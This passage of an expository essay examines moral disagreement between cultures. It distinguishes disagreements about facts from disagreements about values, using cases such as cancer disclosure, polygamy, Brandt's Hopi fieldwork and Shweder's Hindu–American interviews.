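# Moral disagreement between cultures: shared values or incommensurable ones

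## The question and five kinds of moral disagreement

Moral disagreement between cultures arises when two societies, or two communities within one society, disagree about whether a practice is right or wrong. Ancient Greek philosophers discussed such cases, and modern anthropologists have described many more. How deep the differences go is still in dispute. Two peoples with opposite customs may care about the same things but live in different conditions or hold different beliefs about the facts. Or they may care about different things, or about things that cannot be compared on a common scale.

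For a current example from medicine, suppose that an old woman has a fatal cancer and her doctor knows this but she does not. By 1995, ethical and legal thinking about medical decisions in the United States had centred for 25 years on patient autonomy, the principle that patients should learn the facts of their own illness and decide for themselves. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) compared four groups of Americans and found that most of the European-American and African-American subjects favoured that principle, while Korean-American and Mexican-American subjects were more likely to want the family to handle such matters. Ethnicity was the main factor related to attitudes toward telling the truth. The family-centred custom continues in China, where 41 relatives of adult cancer patients described for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* how families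 decided together, negotiated with the medical staff, broke the news themselves and adjusted what they told the patient as treatment went on.

So one community holds that the doctor should tell her and another holds that the doctor should not, and sources explain the disagreement differently. According to Stanford Geriatrics' *Delivery of Care*, some Koreans believe that speaking of death brings it on, and many believe that a patient who learns of a terminal illness will lose the will to live. If these beliefs are the reason, the disagreement is about facts. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (1998), which draws on an interview with a 79-year-old Korean American, reports that elderly Korean Americans expect relatives to shield a gravely ill family member from the diagnosis and to do everything to keep that person alive, and that individual rights alone do not explain what they want.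 That looks more like a difference in values.

The same person can give both sorts of reason. *Cultural differences complicate a terminal cancer diagnosis* (American College of Physicians, 2008) describes an 83-year-old woman of Russian descent whose two sons insisted that the hospital not tell her she had terminal cancer. They said that their father had died of cancer and that their mother was so terrified of the disease that the news would devastate her and might drive her to suicide. They also said that people in Russia consider it cruel to tell someone she has terminal cancer. A psychiatrist could in principle assess the prediction about suicide, whereas the claim about cruelty appeals to a moral standard.

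### Relativism and the reply to it

The scholars who made this problem prominent worked with starker cases. Edward Westermarck, a Finnish social scientist, set out to study moral consciousness "among mankind at large". According to *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*, a later philosopher credited him with coining the phrase "ethical relativity". Westermarck attributed much of the variety in moral opinion to different ideas about what an act is and what its consequences are. But he also held that emotions differ even between people who know exactly the same things, and that this remaining difference rules out a universal moral truth.

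In the United States the main influence was the anthropologist Franz Boas. In *The Mind of Primitive Man*, Boas (1901) wrote that Americans think it base ingratitude to neglect an aged parent. He reported that the Inuit, whom he called Eskimo, had a custom requiring children to kill parents who had grown helpless, and that a child who did not do so was failing in filial duty. Boas described both customs as duties that children owe to their parents. He warned against confusing a people's ethical code, which may outrage outsiders, with the existence of an ethical standard, which he found everywhere. Either side of the later debate can therefore use his example.

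His students Ruth Benedict, Margaret Mead and Melville Herskovits drew relativist conclusions. In 1947, as the United Nations prepared its declaration of human rights, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) appeared in the name of the association's executive board. Herskovits was its author, and he wrote it in a personal capacity, as the association explained much later in its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020). He advanced three propositions:

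- People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals entails respect for cultures.
- Nobody has discovered a technique for ranking cultures by quality.
- Standards and values "are relative to the culture from which they derive", so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code will apply less well to mankind as a whole.

Yet Herskovits also complained that the Western powers had overlooked a "hard core of similarities between cultures". The association has since changed its position. In 1999 its members voted for a declaration committing anthropologists to protecting human rights, and the 2020 statement confirms that commitment.

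Critics of relativism built on the similarities, replying that people may apply the same value in different circumstances, or in the same circumstances with different beliefs, without their values conflicting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) notes that everyone might agree on the importance of human welfare and still promote it by different means. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that when two groups judge a practice in opposite ways, it often has a different meaning for each. Ragsdale revives this argument in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (2003). The philosophers Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have proposed that all societies share a minimal morality.

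Donald Davidson, a philosopher of language, went further and argued that extensive moral disagreement is impossible. To translate a foreign language, a translator must assume that its speakers agree with her on most matters. If they seemed to hold many odd beliefs about trees, she would conclude that she had mistranslated their word for "tree". Davidson thought the same holds for moral words. His opponents answer that "wrong" may be less like "tree" and more like "amusing", since nobody suspects a bad translation merely because two peoples laugh at different things. This is a fair objection, and it leaves the extent of moral disagreement to be settled by evidence.

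The philosopher David Wong emphasises the differences between moralities. He distinguishes a morality centred on relationships, which stresses the goods of family and community, from one centred on rights, which stresses individual autonomy. The two answers to the dying woman's doctor fit these types well, but this does not settle whether each morality also includes the other's goods and ranks them lower.

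The 1947 statement mixed claims that philosophers now distinguish. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that deep moral disagreement between societies is widespread and outweighs their agreement. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group, so "polygamy is wrong" could be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Normative relativism is a moral claim about how people ought to act. Richard Brandt (1967), in *Ethical Relativism*, considers its most interesting form to be the principle that people ought to follow the moral standards of their own group. Other writers use the name for a duty to tolerate people one disagrees with.

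None of these follows from another. Societies could disagree deeply while one of them was right, and a person who thinks that no moral code is uniquely correct may still either condemn or tolerate what others do. Descriptive relativism can nonetheless lend metaethical relativism some support, as Brandt showed. His example assumes that the only reasonable way to correct a moral view is to make its holder impartial and vividly informed. It also assumes that some people are indifferent to equality of welfare while others see it as a basic human right, though both groups have the same beliefs about what equality is and what it would bring. More information would probably change nobody's mind, so one might cautiously conclude that this method cannot resolve every dispute. The argument depends on whether such people exist, which is why the descriptive question comes first.

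Brandt also warned against confusing relativism with the view that the right act depends on the circumstances, a distinction that bears on the case of the dying woman. The principle that one should always do what makes everyone affected as happy as possible can require lying to a mortally ill man who cannot bear the truth, and forbid the same lie to a man who can. The same principle applies in both cases, so the difference in what is right does not imply relativism.

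### Properties, weights and the five kinds

We need a few terms to sort the possible explanations. A verdict is a judgment that an act is right, wrong, better or worse. An action property is a feature that people believe an act has, such as causing pain or going against someone's wishes, described as far as possible without approval or blame. The weight of a property is how strongly it counts for or against an act in a person's or group's verdicts. Two groups have a shared value when a property counts in the same direction for both, even if one group gives it far more weight. The value is unshared if the property counts in opposite directions for the two groups or has weight for only one of them.

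Everyday moral language mixes properties with verdicts. "Cruel" is a thick concept, a word that describes and judges at once. When the Russian woman's sons call it cruel to tell her, a listener cannot know whether they expect more suffering than the doctor does or mind the same suffering more. "Courage" is similarly ambiguous. Warriors and pacifists both value courage if it means facing a difficulty for some perceived good, though they apply the word to very different acts. If it means facing death in battle, they agree about which acts are courageous, but the pacifists do not value them. Whether the two groups share a value therefore depends on how broad the definition is, so it is safer to start with plain descriptions.

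These terms let us distinguish five possible sources of opposite verdicts. Each row of the table illustrates one of them by supposing that it caused the quarrel over the dying woman.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | Telltale evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A different act | One side has in mind naming the disease; the other has in mind announcing that she will soon die. | The two groups describe the act differently, and their verdicts converge once both judge the same full description. |
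| Different beliefs about the act's properties | One side expects the news to destroy her will to live; the other expects her to cope. | Each side grants that it would judge differently if the other's belief were true. |
| Different weights on shared values | Both sides value honesty and peace of mind; one puts honesty first and the other puts peace of mind first. | Each side feels the force of the other's reason, and a large enough change in what is at stake reverses its verdict. |
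| An unshared value | One side counts her own choice as a reason; the other sees no reason in it. | With everything else equal, the property changes one group's verdicts and leaves the other's alone, or pushes them the opposite way. |
| No common measure | Both sides value honesty and peace of mind, and neither can state how much of one would make up for losing some of the other. | People on both sides recognise both values but can give no rate of exchange, even after careful thought. |

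People who support disclosing a diagnosis may not support disclosing a bad prognosis. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* reports that 90.5% of participants in Saudi Arabia preferred straightforward disclosure of a cancer diagnosis. Far fewer supported disclosing a bad prognosis: 36.3% of patients, 25.3% of the general public and 6.7% of clinicians. The same person could therefore answer yes or no to a question about "telling the patient the truth", depending on whether she had the diagnosis or the prognosis in mind. Opinion can also vary widely within one country, which is a reason to be wary of phrases such as "the Saudi view".

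Values with no common measure can also produce opposite verdicts, though it is less obvious how. If no amount of honesty equals a given amount of peace, reasoning about amounts may fail to settle what the doctor should do. Each community still has to do something, and different communities may follow opposite customs. An observer who sees only the customs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the communities give the two values different weights.

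A real dispute can belong to several kinds at once. The two sons offered both a prediction and a standard, so settling the disagreement about suicide might not settle the one about cruelty. Knowing which kinds are present matters in practice because better information can help with a dispute about beliefs but will do little for one about weights. Sutrop, in *Deep Conceptual Moral Disagreements*, likewise holds that responding adequately to a disagreement depends on knowing its type. The sources of disagreement she lists are different conceptions of the good life, incommensurable fundamental values, different motivating reasons and different concepts of morality. Her list mainly covers disputes that persist after people agree on the facts, so it divides the last three rows of the table more finely and is less useful for the first two.

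The telltale signs are evidence but not proof. Brandt asked whether theft is the same thing in societies with different systems of property, and whether anyone can be sure that a Navajo speaker who condemns an act means what an English speaker means by "morally wrong". Questionnaires raise the same difficulty because they need measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every group compared. Ragsdale asked people to rank a standard list of values and then to explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked a value differently tended to understand it differently. For example, one person who put "equality" first meant something very different by it from another who put it last. An apparent difference in how much weight people give a value may therefore be a difference in what they mean by it.

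Some disputes, such as the standard case of abortion, are also hard to place in the table because people disagree about what counts as a property. Ragsdale traces the opposed verdicts on abortion to opposed beliefs about whether the fetus is a fully human being, and so treats them as verdicts on acts with different meanings. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, whom Sutrop follows, thinks that "the fetus is a person" belongs to a whole system of propositions and ways of living, so evidence can't correct it as it could an isolated belief. If calling something a person already means that killing it is gravely wrong, then "person" is a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates, and disagreement about whether the fetus is a person is partly the moral disagreement itself.

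### Fundamental, radical and incommensurable

"Fundamental", "irreconcilable" and "incommensurable" mean different things, though writers often treat them as three strengths of one idea. A disagreement can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Brandt called a disagreement "fundamental" if perfect agreement about the properties of the thing judged would not remove it. To show that such disagreements exist, one would have to find two individuals or cultures who attribute identical properties to an act and still appraise it differently. This report therefore counts a disagreement as fundamental when both sides attribute the same relevant properties to an act but reach opposed verdicts on it. Disputes about how much weight values should get, about unshared values, and about values with no common measure can qualify, but disputes that come wholly from judging different acts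 or holding different beliefs cannot.

Brandt's illustration resembles the custom Boas reported. One group approves of children killing their parents once the parents reach a certain age, and another strongly disapproves. If the first group thinks the killing is necessary for the parents' welfare in the afterlife, both groups may accept the principle that children should do whatever their parents' long-run welfare requires. The disagreement is then about the afterlife and is not fundamental. But Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi convinced him that some differences between Hopi and white American morality did not come from differences in belief. He also reported that by the 1960s social scientists had largely given up the idea of unlimited moral diversity. They expected agreement on matters that affect a group's survival, such as homicide, and fundamental differences in other areas.

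Whether a disagreement is fundamental depends on the judgments people make now, but whether it is irreconcilable depends on what they would judge later, under conditions that may never occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances, meaning the best that human inquirers could hope to reach. A researcher can find a fundamental disagreement by asking people what they believe about an act and how they judge it. To call the disagreement radical, the researcher must also predict what those people would think without their errors, biases and failures of imagination.

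Fundamental and radical disagreement can each occur without the other. Suppose that a son and a doctor agree about everything the dying woman would feel and do, but the son opposes telling her because he dreads the conversation and has never examined that motive. Their disagreement is fundamental, but it may not be radical, since an hour's honest reflection might end it. Now suppose that two peoples share every moral principle but disagree about whether the dead need vigorous bodies. The living may never be able to settle that question. The two peoples' disagreement about killing aged parents would then be radical without being fundamental, because the part they cannot resolve is about a belief about the world.

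In what some philosophers call semi-fundamental disagreement, both sides hold the same moral rule but apply it differently to the same situation, and better information would not bring them together. Two families might both accept that one must treat the dying with kindness and agree about how the woman would take the news, yet one thinks it kind to tell her and the other thinks it kind to keep silent. This is a fundamental disagreement on Brandt's definition, since the families agree on the properties and reach opposite verdicts, but not on a definition that reserves the word for clashes of principle. In the table it is closest to different weights, because the families differ over how much candour and comfort each contribute to kindness. Interviewers will record agreement here if they ask only which rules people accept, but a conflict of values if they ask only for verdicts.

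Incommensurability differs from disagreement in being a relation between values rather than between people. Values are incommensurable when they have no common measure by which amounts of one can be compared with amounts of the other. One person can face such values alone. For example, a daughter who wants to be truthful to her mother and also wants her mother's last months to be calm may find no scale on which to compare the two. Two sides of a dispute can also recognise the same incommensurability, each accepting that the other has chosen one of two goods that nobody can weigh against each other. Conversely, two cultures may disagree indefinitely about values that do have a common measure, because each ranks them differently.

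"Incommensurable" has a second use, which can cause confusion. Sutrop describes the positions in a deep disagreement as seemingly incommensurable because the parties do not rely on the same rules for making and justifying judgments, which is a claim about ways of reasoning. Two schools of thought that care about a single value could be incommensurable in this sense, while two people who reason alike might not be, even if they have no way to trade off honesty against peace of mind.

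Incommensurable values are different from incomparable options, which are options where neither is better and the two are not equally good. Incommensurable values can lead to incomparable options, and philosophers have devised tests for when they do, but many choices stay easy. Someone who has no common scale for honesty and peace of mind can still see that a small evasion that spares a dying woman a week of terror is better than a blunt announcement made to save the doctor five minutes. Incommensurability also does not by itself support relativism. Sutrop notes that some philosophers who believe in objective moral truth explain part of the world's moral disagreement by saying that the values in question are objectively incommensurable.

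## Checking that both cultures are judging the same action

Two people who give opposite verdicts may not have the same act in mind, and a researcher should rule this out before looking for any deeper disagreement. Karl Duncker explained why in a 1939 article on ethical relativity. Relativists of his time observed that some peoples condemn what others approve, and concluded that nothing in the psychology of morality is constant. As Ragsdale recounts, Duncker objected that opposed verdicts support this conclusion only if the practice has the same meaning for both groups, which relativists had assumed without checking. He used "meaning" to refer to the features of the situation, as the people involved understand it, that bear on what they do.

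One of Duncker's examples was lending money at interest. In biblical times this was the sin of usury, but today most people accept it. In the older economy people generally borrowed out of desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was profiting from their distress. Under capitalism borrowers often put the money into a business, and interest gives the lender a share of the profit. Duncker concluded that the example contains "two different meanings of money-lending" and that people judge each one differently, while their view of exploiting the needy has stayed the same.

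If this explanation is right and the underlying value stayed the same, people today should still object to lenders who profit from desperation, and people in the past should have objected less to interest on a merchant's venture. The first prediction holds fairly well, since many countries cap interest on consumer loans and payday lenders attract much the same criticism that usurers once did. The second is more doubtful. Aristotle complained that money is barren and that making it breed is unnatural, an objection that applies to a merchant's loan as much as to a loan for bread. The changed role of lending probably explains much, but not all, of the change in how people judge it.

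The social psychologist Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952. He wrote that the essential claim of relativism is that people can attach "different and opposed evaluations" to "the identical situation". If the situations are not identical, the claim has no support. Asch also thought that relativists make the same mistake as absolutists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever the circumstances. Both assume that an act means the same thing in every setting. Absolutists say, for example, that charging interest is wrong. Relativists collect such unconditional judgments from many societies, see that they contradict one another, and conclude that there are no fixed principles. If an act's meaning depends on its setting, many of these contradictions disappear.

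Ragsdale (2021), in *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience*, concludes from this that moral differences between societies may be differences in how people understand a situation, and so may be reconcilable. In his earlier paper, he cautions that even if all moral differences came from different understandings, somebody would still have to work out which understanding was accurate.

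Survey researchers often make the assumption that Asch criticised. Milton Rokeach, who designed the value-ranking survey that Ragsdale used, assumed that each word on it means the same to everyone. Ragsdale finds the same assumption in Shalom Schwartz's cross-cultural research, which uses a modified version of the survey. Yet Ragsdale's participants who ranked "equality" differently also meant different things by it. If someone who ranks it first is thinking of equal treatment in court and someone who ranks it last is thinking of equal incomes, their rankings do not show that they disagree about either. But someone may also describe equality in unflattering terms because they already dislike it.

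### Asking for descriptions before verdicts

An interviewer can check for different acts by putting four questions to people on each side before asking whether the act is right:

1. What is the person doing?
2. Whom does it affect, and how?
3. What is it for?
4. What else could the person do, and what would happen then?

The interviewer asks people to describe the act before they judge it, because people who have just condemned an act are likely to describe it in a way that justifies their verdict. She then writes a single description that includes everything either side thought important, and asks both sides to judge that. If they disagreed before but agree now, they were judging different acts, and if they still disagree, the disagreement has another cause.

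What a researcher learns about a practice also depends on whom she interviews. In *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, Wainryb and Recchia object to research that treats a culture as having a single insider's point of view. Men and women, adults and children, and rich and poor often disagree about what a practice means, and people describe a harm differently depending on whether they suffered it or caused it. An interviewer who speaks only to household heads will learn only their view of what a custom is for.

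In one study that Wainryb and Recchia discuss, Chinese adolescents and adults judged lies told out of modesty more favourably than Americans did. But within each country, people who scored higher on collectivism and lower on individualism also tended to judge such lies more favourably. An interviewer in either country could therefore check whether people are judging the same action by asking if they see the modest speaker as deceiving someone or as politely declining praise.

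People being interviewed may not mention what everyone present takes for granted. Zinken and Costall (2019), in *Diversity and Invariance in Human Social Action*, draw on Duncker to argue that researchers comparing cultures should look closely at actions in the situations where people perform them. They hold that an action has no ready-made meaning before someone performs it in a situation, and that attention to the situation reveals the constant features that make a local custom understandable.

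### Polygamy

Polygamy is a common example of opposed moral judgments. The Hildebrand Project (2023) describes a Muslim who has several wives in perfectly good conscience and a Christian who finds this immoral and impure. It adds that opinions also vary within a single period and within one person's lifetime, but denies that relativism follows from these differences.

We know each man's verdict but not what he thinks the act is. Suppose a married man takes a widow as his second wife. The answers below are invented, but people could sincerely give them.

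| Question | A husband where polygamy is customary | A Christian critic |
|---|---|---|
| What is he doing? | Taking on a second household that he must support | Breaking his promise to be faithful to one woman |
| Whom does it affect? | A widow, who gains a home, and a first wife, who knew this could happen | A first wife, who loses what he promised her |
| What is it for? | Providing for the widow and having more children | Satisfying his own desires |
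| What else could he do? | Leave the widow alone with no income | Stay faithful, while the widow earns her own living or marries someone else |

Many of these differences could reflect different circumstances. If only the Christian marriage vow excludes other partners, only the Christian husband breaks his word by marrying again. A widow who can't own land or earn a wage needs a husband more than a widow who can. Someone who believes that spouses should keep their promises and that nobody should leave a widow destitute could consistently approve of the second marriage in one society and condemn it in the other.

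To find out whether circumstances explain the whole disagreement, the interviewer can describe one case to both sides. The husband never promised to have only one wife, his first wife agrees, the widow has no other means of support, and he treats both women fairly. A critic who now accepts the marriage was objecting to something in the original circumstances, such as the broken promise, while one who still calls it impure disagrees with the defender about the same act. The interviewer should also ask the defender about a less favorable case, in which the widow has a good income and the first wife objects.

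The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that different circumstances explain only part of the variation between moral codes. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he granted that people who apply the same general principles in different circumstances will arrive at different rules, but he thought that people do not derive all their moral judgments from general principles. Some things provoke immediate approval or disgust in one person and a completely different response in another. "Impure" may express a response of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who explain a dispute by circumstances must also show that theirs is the best explanation, not just a possible one.

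### Loaded words and translation

"Impure" is also a thick concept, and people asked for a plain description often reply with such words. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that the descriptive part of these words limits how far people can disagree. She was responding to emotivism, the theory that moral judgments express attitudes, which seemed to let people condemn anything. Her example was "rude", which has shared criteria, so not just anything can count as rude. If someone called it rude to tie one's shoelaces in an empty room, we would wonder whether they knew what the word meant. Foot argued that words for virtues and obligations also have shared criteria.

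Foot's argument works well for some disputes. Suppose hosts in one country think it rude for guests to keep their shoes on, and hosts in another do not mind. If rudeness means showing disrespect, both groups may object equally to disrespect and differ only about whether wearing shoes indoors shows it. Courage is a harder case, because whether warriors and pacifists both value it depends on how broadly one defines the word, and Foot later conceded part of this point. Her defenders can still say that all societies value courage within fairly narrow limits, but that claim needs evidence from actual societies. An interviewer who hears a thick word can ask the speaker what would have to change before they stopped using it. If the speaker can name no such change, they may be using the word to express little besides approval or disapproval.

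When the two sides speak different languages, the interviewer must also trust a translation. Donald Davidson argued that a translator has to assume wide agreement, because she must work out both what people mean and what they believe from the same evidence, which is what they say and when they say it. If a people seemed to call kindness, honesty and keeping promises "wrong", she would do better to look for another translation of the word.

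Critics also reply that Davidson's argument might guarantee agreement only on very basic evaluations, leaving room for serious disagreement about everything else. The argument does allow for particular disputes, and it can be used to recognise them. If two peoples apply their words for "wrong" in the same way to murder, theft and lying, but differently to polygamy, the translation is probably sound and the disagreement about polygamy is probably real. An interviewer can therefore test a translation on a dozen uncontroversial acts before asking about the controversial one.

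### Communities with different types of action

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. David Velleman, who defends a form of relativism, holds that communities differ in the types of action they construct for their members, as well as in vocabulary. For example, a man can live with two women in any country, but he can marry the second only where plural marriage exists. Velleman thinks that reasons for acting also depend on the community, because they arise from people's need to make sense to one another. In his view, communities that lack a common set of actions cannot straightforwardly disagree about an action. They deal with the same basic themes of morality in incompatible ways, and each morality is valid only locally.

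Duncker and Velleman both deny that distant cultures usually judge the same act in opposite ways, but they draw opposite conclusions. Duncker thought that people who understand an act the same way will judge it the same way, so differences in meaning count against relativism. Velleman thinks that reasons exist only within a community's perspective, so nobody can show that one community's way of acting is rationally superior to another's. Once both sides accept a full description of an act, Duncker's view predicts that their verdicts will converge, while Velleman's gives no reason to expect this, so whether they converge is some evidence about who is right in that case.

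Velleman's account is also less convincing when communities have to deal with each other. If a man with two wives applies to bring both to a country that recognises only one, an official must decide whether to admit them both. The man and the official can disagree about that decision even if they understand marriage in entirely different ways.

### Experiments on disputes with distant cultures

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people think moral questions have correct answers. Hagop Sarkissian finds this view in the work of Michael Smith, among others. If it is right, people should say that when two judges disagree about a moral question, at least one is mistaken. Sarkissian and four colleagues tested this in 2011. Participants read about a man who buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a random passer-by. One judge, an American, thinks this is wrong, and a second thinks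 it is permissible. Depending on the version, the second judge was another American, a member of an isolated Amazonian people, or an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology. The more distant the second judge, the less people agreed that somebody must be mistaken, which looks like relativism.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants imagined the distant judges were judging a different act. The story left out whether the victim had consented or had done something to deserve the attack, so a participant might suppose that the Amazonian was thinking of a ritual. The researchers repeated the experiment with 615 American residents, using either a stabbing or a father's killing of his unattractive child. They also asked what participants had assumed about the second judge, including whether he understood that the victim did not want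 to be harmed. In another experiment, with 244 people, they specified that the stabbing victim was innocent and unwilling and that the child was healthy. The scores in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Second judge | "At least one must be mistaken", 2011 | Same question, 2021 | Second judge understood the aversion to harm, 2021 | Only the judge who condemns the act is correct, fuller description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
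| American | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 82% |
| Amazonian | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74% |
| Extraterrestrial | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 53% |

Participants who thought the second judge understood the aversion to harm were more likely to say that someone was mistaken. This assumption explained only part of the effect, since distance still made a difference after the researchers controlled for it. With the fuller description, however, a large majority sided with the American against the Amazonian, and the difference between 82% and 74% could have been due to chance.

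Participants still disagreed about the extraterrestrial, so Sousa and colleagues ran another experiment that varied what it understood. Whether it understood the act mattered most to participants. When it did not understand that humans dislike being stabbed because it hurts, 48% said that only the American was correct. When it did understand this, 70% did, even though the extraterrestrial still felt no pain, love or friendship itself.

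All the participants in the 2021 work lived in the United States, and the researchers changed both the description and the answer options, so nobody knows which change raised the figures. Nearly a quarter of participants also said that both judges were correct when the unfeeling extraterrestrial fully understood the stabbing. The distant judges were fictional, so the results show how Americans interpret a puzzling verdict from far away, but not whether real people in distant cultures have a different act in mind when they give one.

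### What would count against Duncker

Duncker proposed that people who attach the same meaning to an act will always judge it in the same way. Defenders of this hypothesis can easily make it impossible to refute by treating every difference in judgment as proof of a difference in meaning. We would then learn nothing from it about any culture.

This risk is greater if, as Ragsdale suggests, people often project a fixed context onto the things they judge and "the binding context is unconscious". If two people describe an act identically but judge it in opposite ways, a defender could reply that their unconscious contexts must differ, and an interviewer would have no obvious way to check.

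The last experiment by Sousa and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a difference in meaning. American participants read about an elder in an Amazonian community who stabs a young man in the arm. When the elder did it to demonstrate his power, against the young man's will, 81% agreed that the act was wrong whatever the local norms. When he did it as a rite of passage into manhood, 43% agreed. This supports Duncker, because much the same physical act drew different verdicts when its purpose differed.

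But the people who read about the rite of passage split almost evenly, though they all read the same text. Duncker could answer that they understood it differently. Across the experiment, participants who saw more injustice were much more likely to call the act wrong regardless of the norms, with a correlation of 0.74. But calling an act unjust is already close to calling it wrong. Ratings of the victim's pain and loss of well-being, which are more descriptive, did not significantly predict the answers once the analysis included injustice and selfishness. Counting perceived injustice as part of an act's meaning would save Duncker's hypothesis, but would reduce it to little more than the claim that people who think an act unjust tend to think it wrong.

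A version that researchers can test would restrict meaning to plainly described action properties and would require them to record those properties separately from the verdicts. Several results would then count against it:

- Readers who see the descriptions without the verdicts find no difference between the two cultures, although the verdicts differ sharply.
- Each side can restate the other's understanding of the act to the other's satisfaction, and they still disagree about the same fully described case.
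- The two sides do describe the act differently, but removing the difference changes nobody's verdict. A critic of polygamy who learns that the husband broke no promise, for example, condemns the marriage exactly as before.

One well-documented case in which two cultures understand an action the same way but judge it differently would refute the claim that differences in value always come with differences in meaning. Differences in meaning could still explain many other disputes. Brandt believed he had found such disagreements in value among the Hopi.

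## Separating factual beliefs from values in interviews and experiments

Two groups can have the same act in mind, yet one may believe that it hurts someone, offends a spirit or makes a child behave better, while the other does not. The second check is to find out what each side believes about the act's nature and effects, and whether they would still disagree morally if they shared those beliefs. Anthropologists had seldom done this when Brandt began his work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* explains that a typical ethnography gave little guidance on how much of a people's moral outlook came from their religion or cosmology. So Brandt went to the American Southwest to ask the Hopi himself.

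### Brandt and the Hopi birds

Brandt reported in 1954 that Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as pets. They tied the birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom survived long. "Sometimes they get tired and die," one informant told him. "Nobody objects to this." Many white Americans would have objected, and Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference.

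Brandt's Hopi informants did not believe that birds feel no pain, or that an animal that suffers is rewarded in the afterlife. With either belief, they could have shared the white Americans' objection to cruelty and seen no cruelty in the game. Doris and Stich report in *As a Matter of Fact* that Brandt found the Hopi regarded animals as "closer to the human species than does the average white man", which one might expect to make them more protective of birds. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that the uncertainties of ethnography make it hard to be confident.

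The warning is apt, because Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. To invent an example, Hopi parents might have believed that children learn gentleness from losing a few birds. But he ruled out the most likely explanations, and the disagreement that remains looks fundamental. It concerns how much a bird's pain counts against a children's game. We can't tell from this case alone whether the Hopi gave the pain little weight or none. An interviewer could find out by asking them about someone who torments a bird for no reason. If they objected, both groups would share the value and differ only in the weight they give it.

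The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams rejected Brandt's inference. She argued in 1997, building on Duncker's point about the meaning of situations, that every institution, utterance and behaviour has a meaning peculiar to its culture, so nobody can be certain that two cultures are disputing the same thing. She considered this difficulty "insuperable" for anyone who claims that cultures disagree intractably.

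Brandt's defenders reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if his critic is right, people who believe in deep moral agreement can't appeal to evidence either. They also think she is too pessimistic about what careful observation and interviews can achieve. Brandt did ask his informants how they saw the animals, so the objection is a reason for researchers to gather more detail. It has more force against short reports, because readers can learn little from a sentence or two from one informant about what the game meant to the adults who watched it. John Ladd, another philosopher, did fieldwork with the Navajo at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* describes his conclusions about moral disagreement as somewhat more hopeful than Brandt's, though perhaps not radically at odds with them.

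### A haircut, a chicken and a widow's fish

In the 1970s the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel used standard questions to try to show that young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his test. People who call an act wrong then answer two more questions: would it still be wrong if a person in authority allowed it, and would it be wrong in another place or at another time? Children typically answer that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says and wherever it happens, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school permitted it. Most children draw this distinction by their fourth birthday.

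Turiel held that people give the moral pattern of answers only when they see harm, injustice or a violation of rights. If that is true everywhere, two cultures that moralise different acts will often disagree about which acts cause harm, and much of their disagreement will be about facts.

Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller challenged this in 1987. They interviewed orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, and Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. The questions covered practices including forms of address, sleeping arrangements, diet, dress, begging, wife-beating and funeral rites. The table shows three of the cases, with the beliefs that other psychologists later proposed to explain them.

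| Case | Hindus in Bhubaneswar | Americans in Chicago | Hindu belief that may explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man out walking kicks a dog that is asleep on the road. | Morally wrong | Morally wrong | None needed |
| The day after his father's death, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken. | A serious moral wrong | Not wrong | The father's soul will not receive salvation. |
| A widow eats fish two or three times a week. | A serious moral wrong | Not wrong | Fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite. She may have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. |

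Shweder and his colleagues saw no obvious harm, injustice or violation of rights in the son's meal or the widow's. They concluded that the Hindus moralised a much wider range of acts than Turiel's theory allows and treated hardly any rules as mere conventions.

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year by pointing to the beliefs in the last column, one of which Shweder himself had recorded in an earlier paper. On their reading, Hindus and Americans both condemn acts that cause terrible suffering but differ about whether eating chicken and fish can cause it. The Hindus moralised more acts because they believed more acts do harm.

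This reading is plausible, but it shows only that the beliefs could explain the verdicts. It also explains the verdict on the chicken better than the verdict on the fish. Almost anyone who believed that eating a meal would prevent his father's salvation would put it off. The verdict on the widow also depends on a premise about what she owes her husband after his death. An American who came to believe in such spirits might pity the husband and still think that his widow was free to take a lover. If so, correcting beliefs about fish and spirits would leave a fundamental disagreement about widowhood, which the food rule had hidden.

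### Changing the facts and asking again

Researchers can test whether factual beliefs affect moral judgments by changing the facts of a case and asking people to judge it again. When Cecilia Wainryb did this in 1991, people's judgments changed with the factual assumptions. But to show that factual beliefs explain a disagreement between two cultures, a researcher has to ask people from both to judge the case under the same assumptions.

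The strongest design does so in four steps, which the widow's case can illustrate:

1. Before anyone gives a verdict, ask people on both sides what they think the act does, and to whom.
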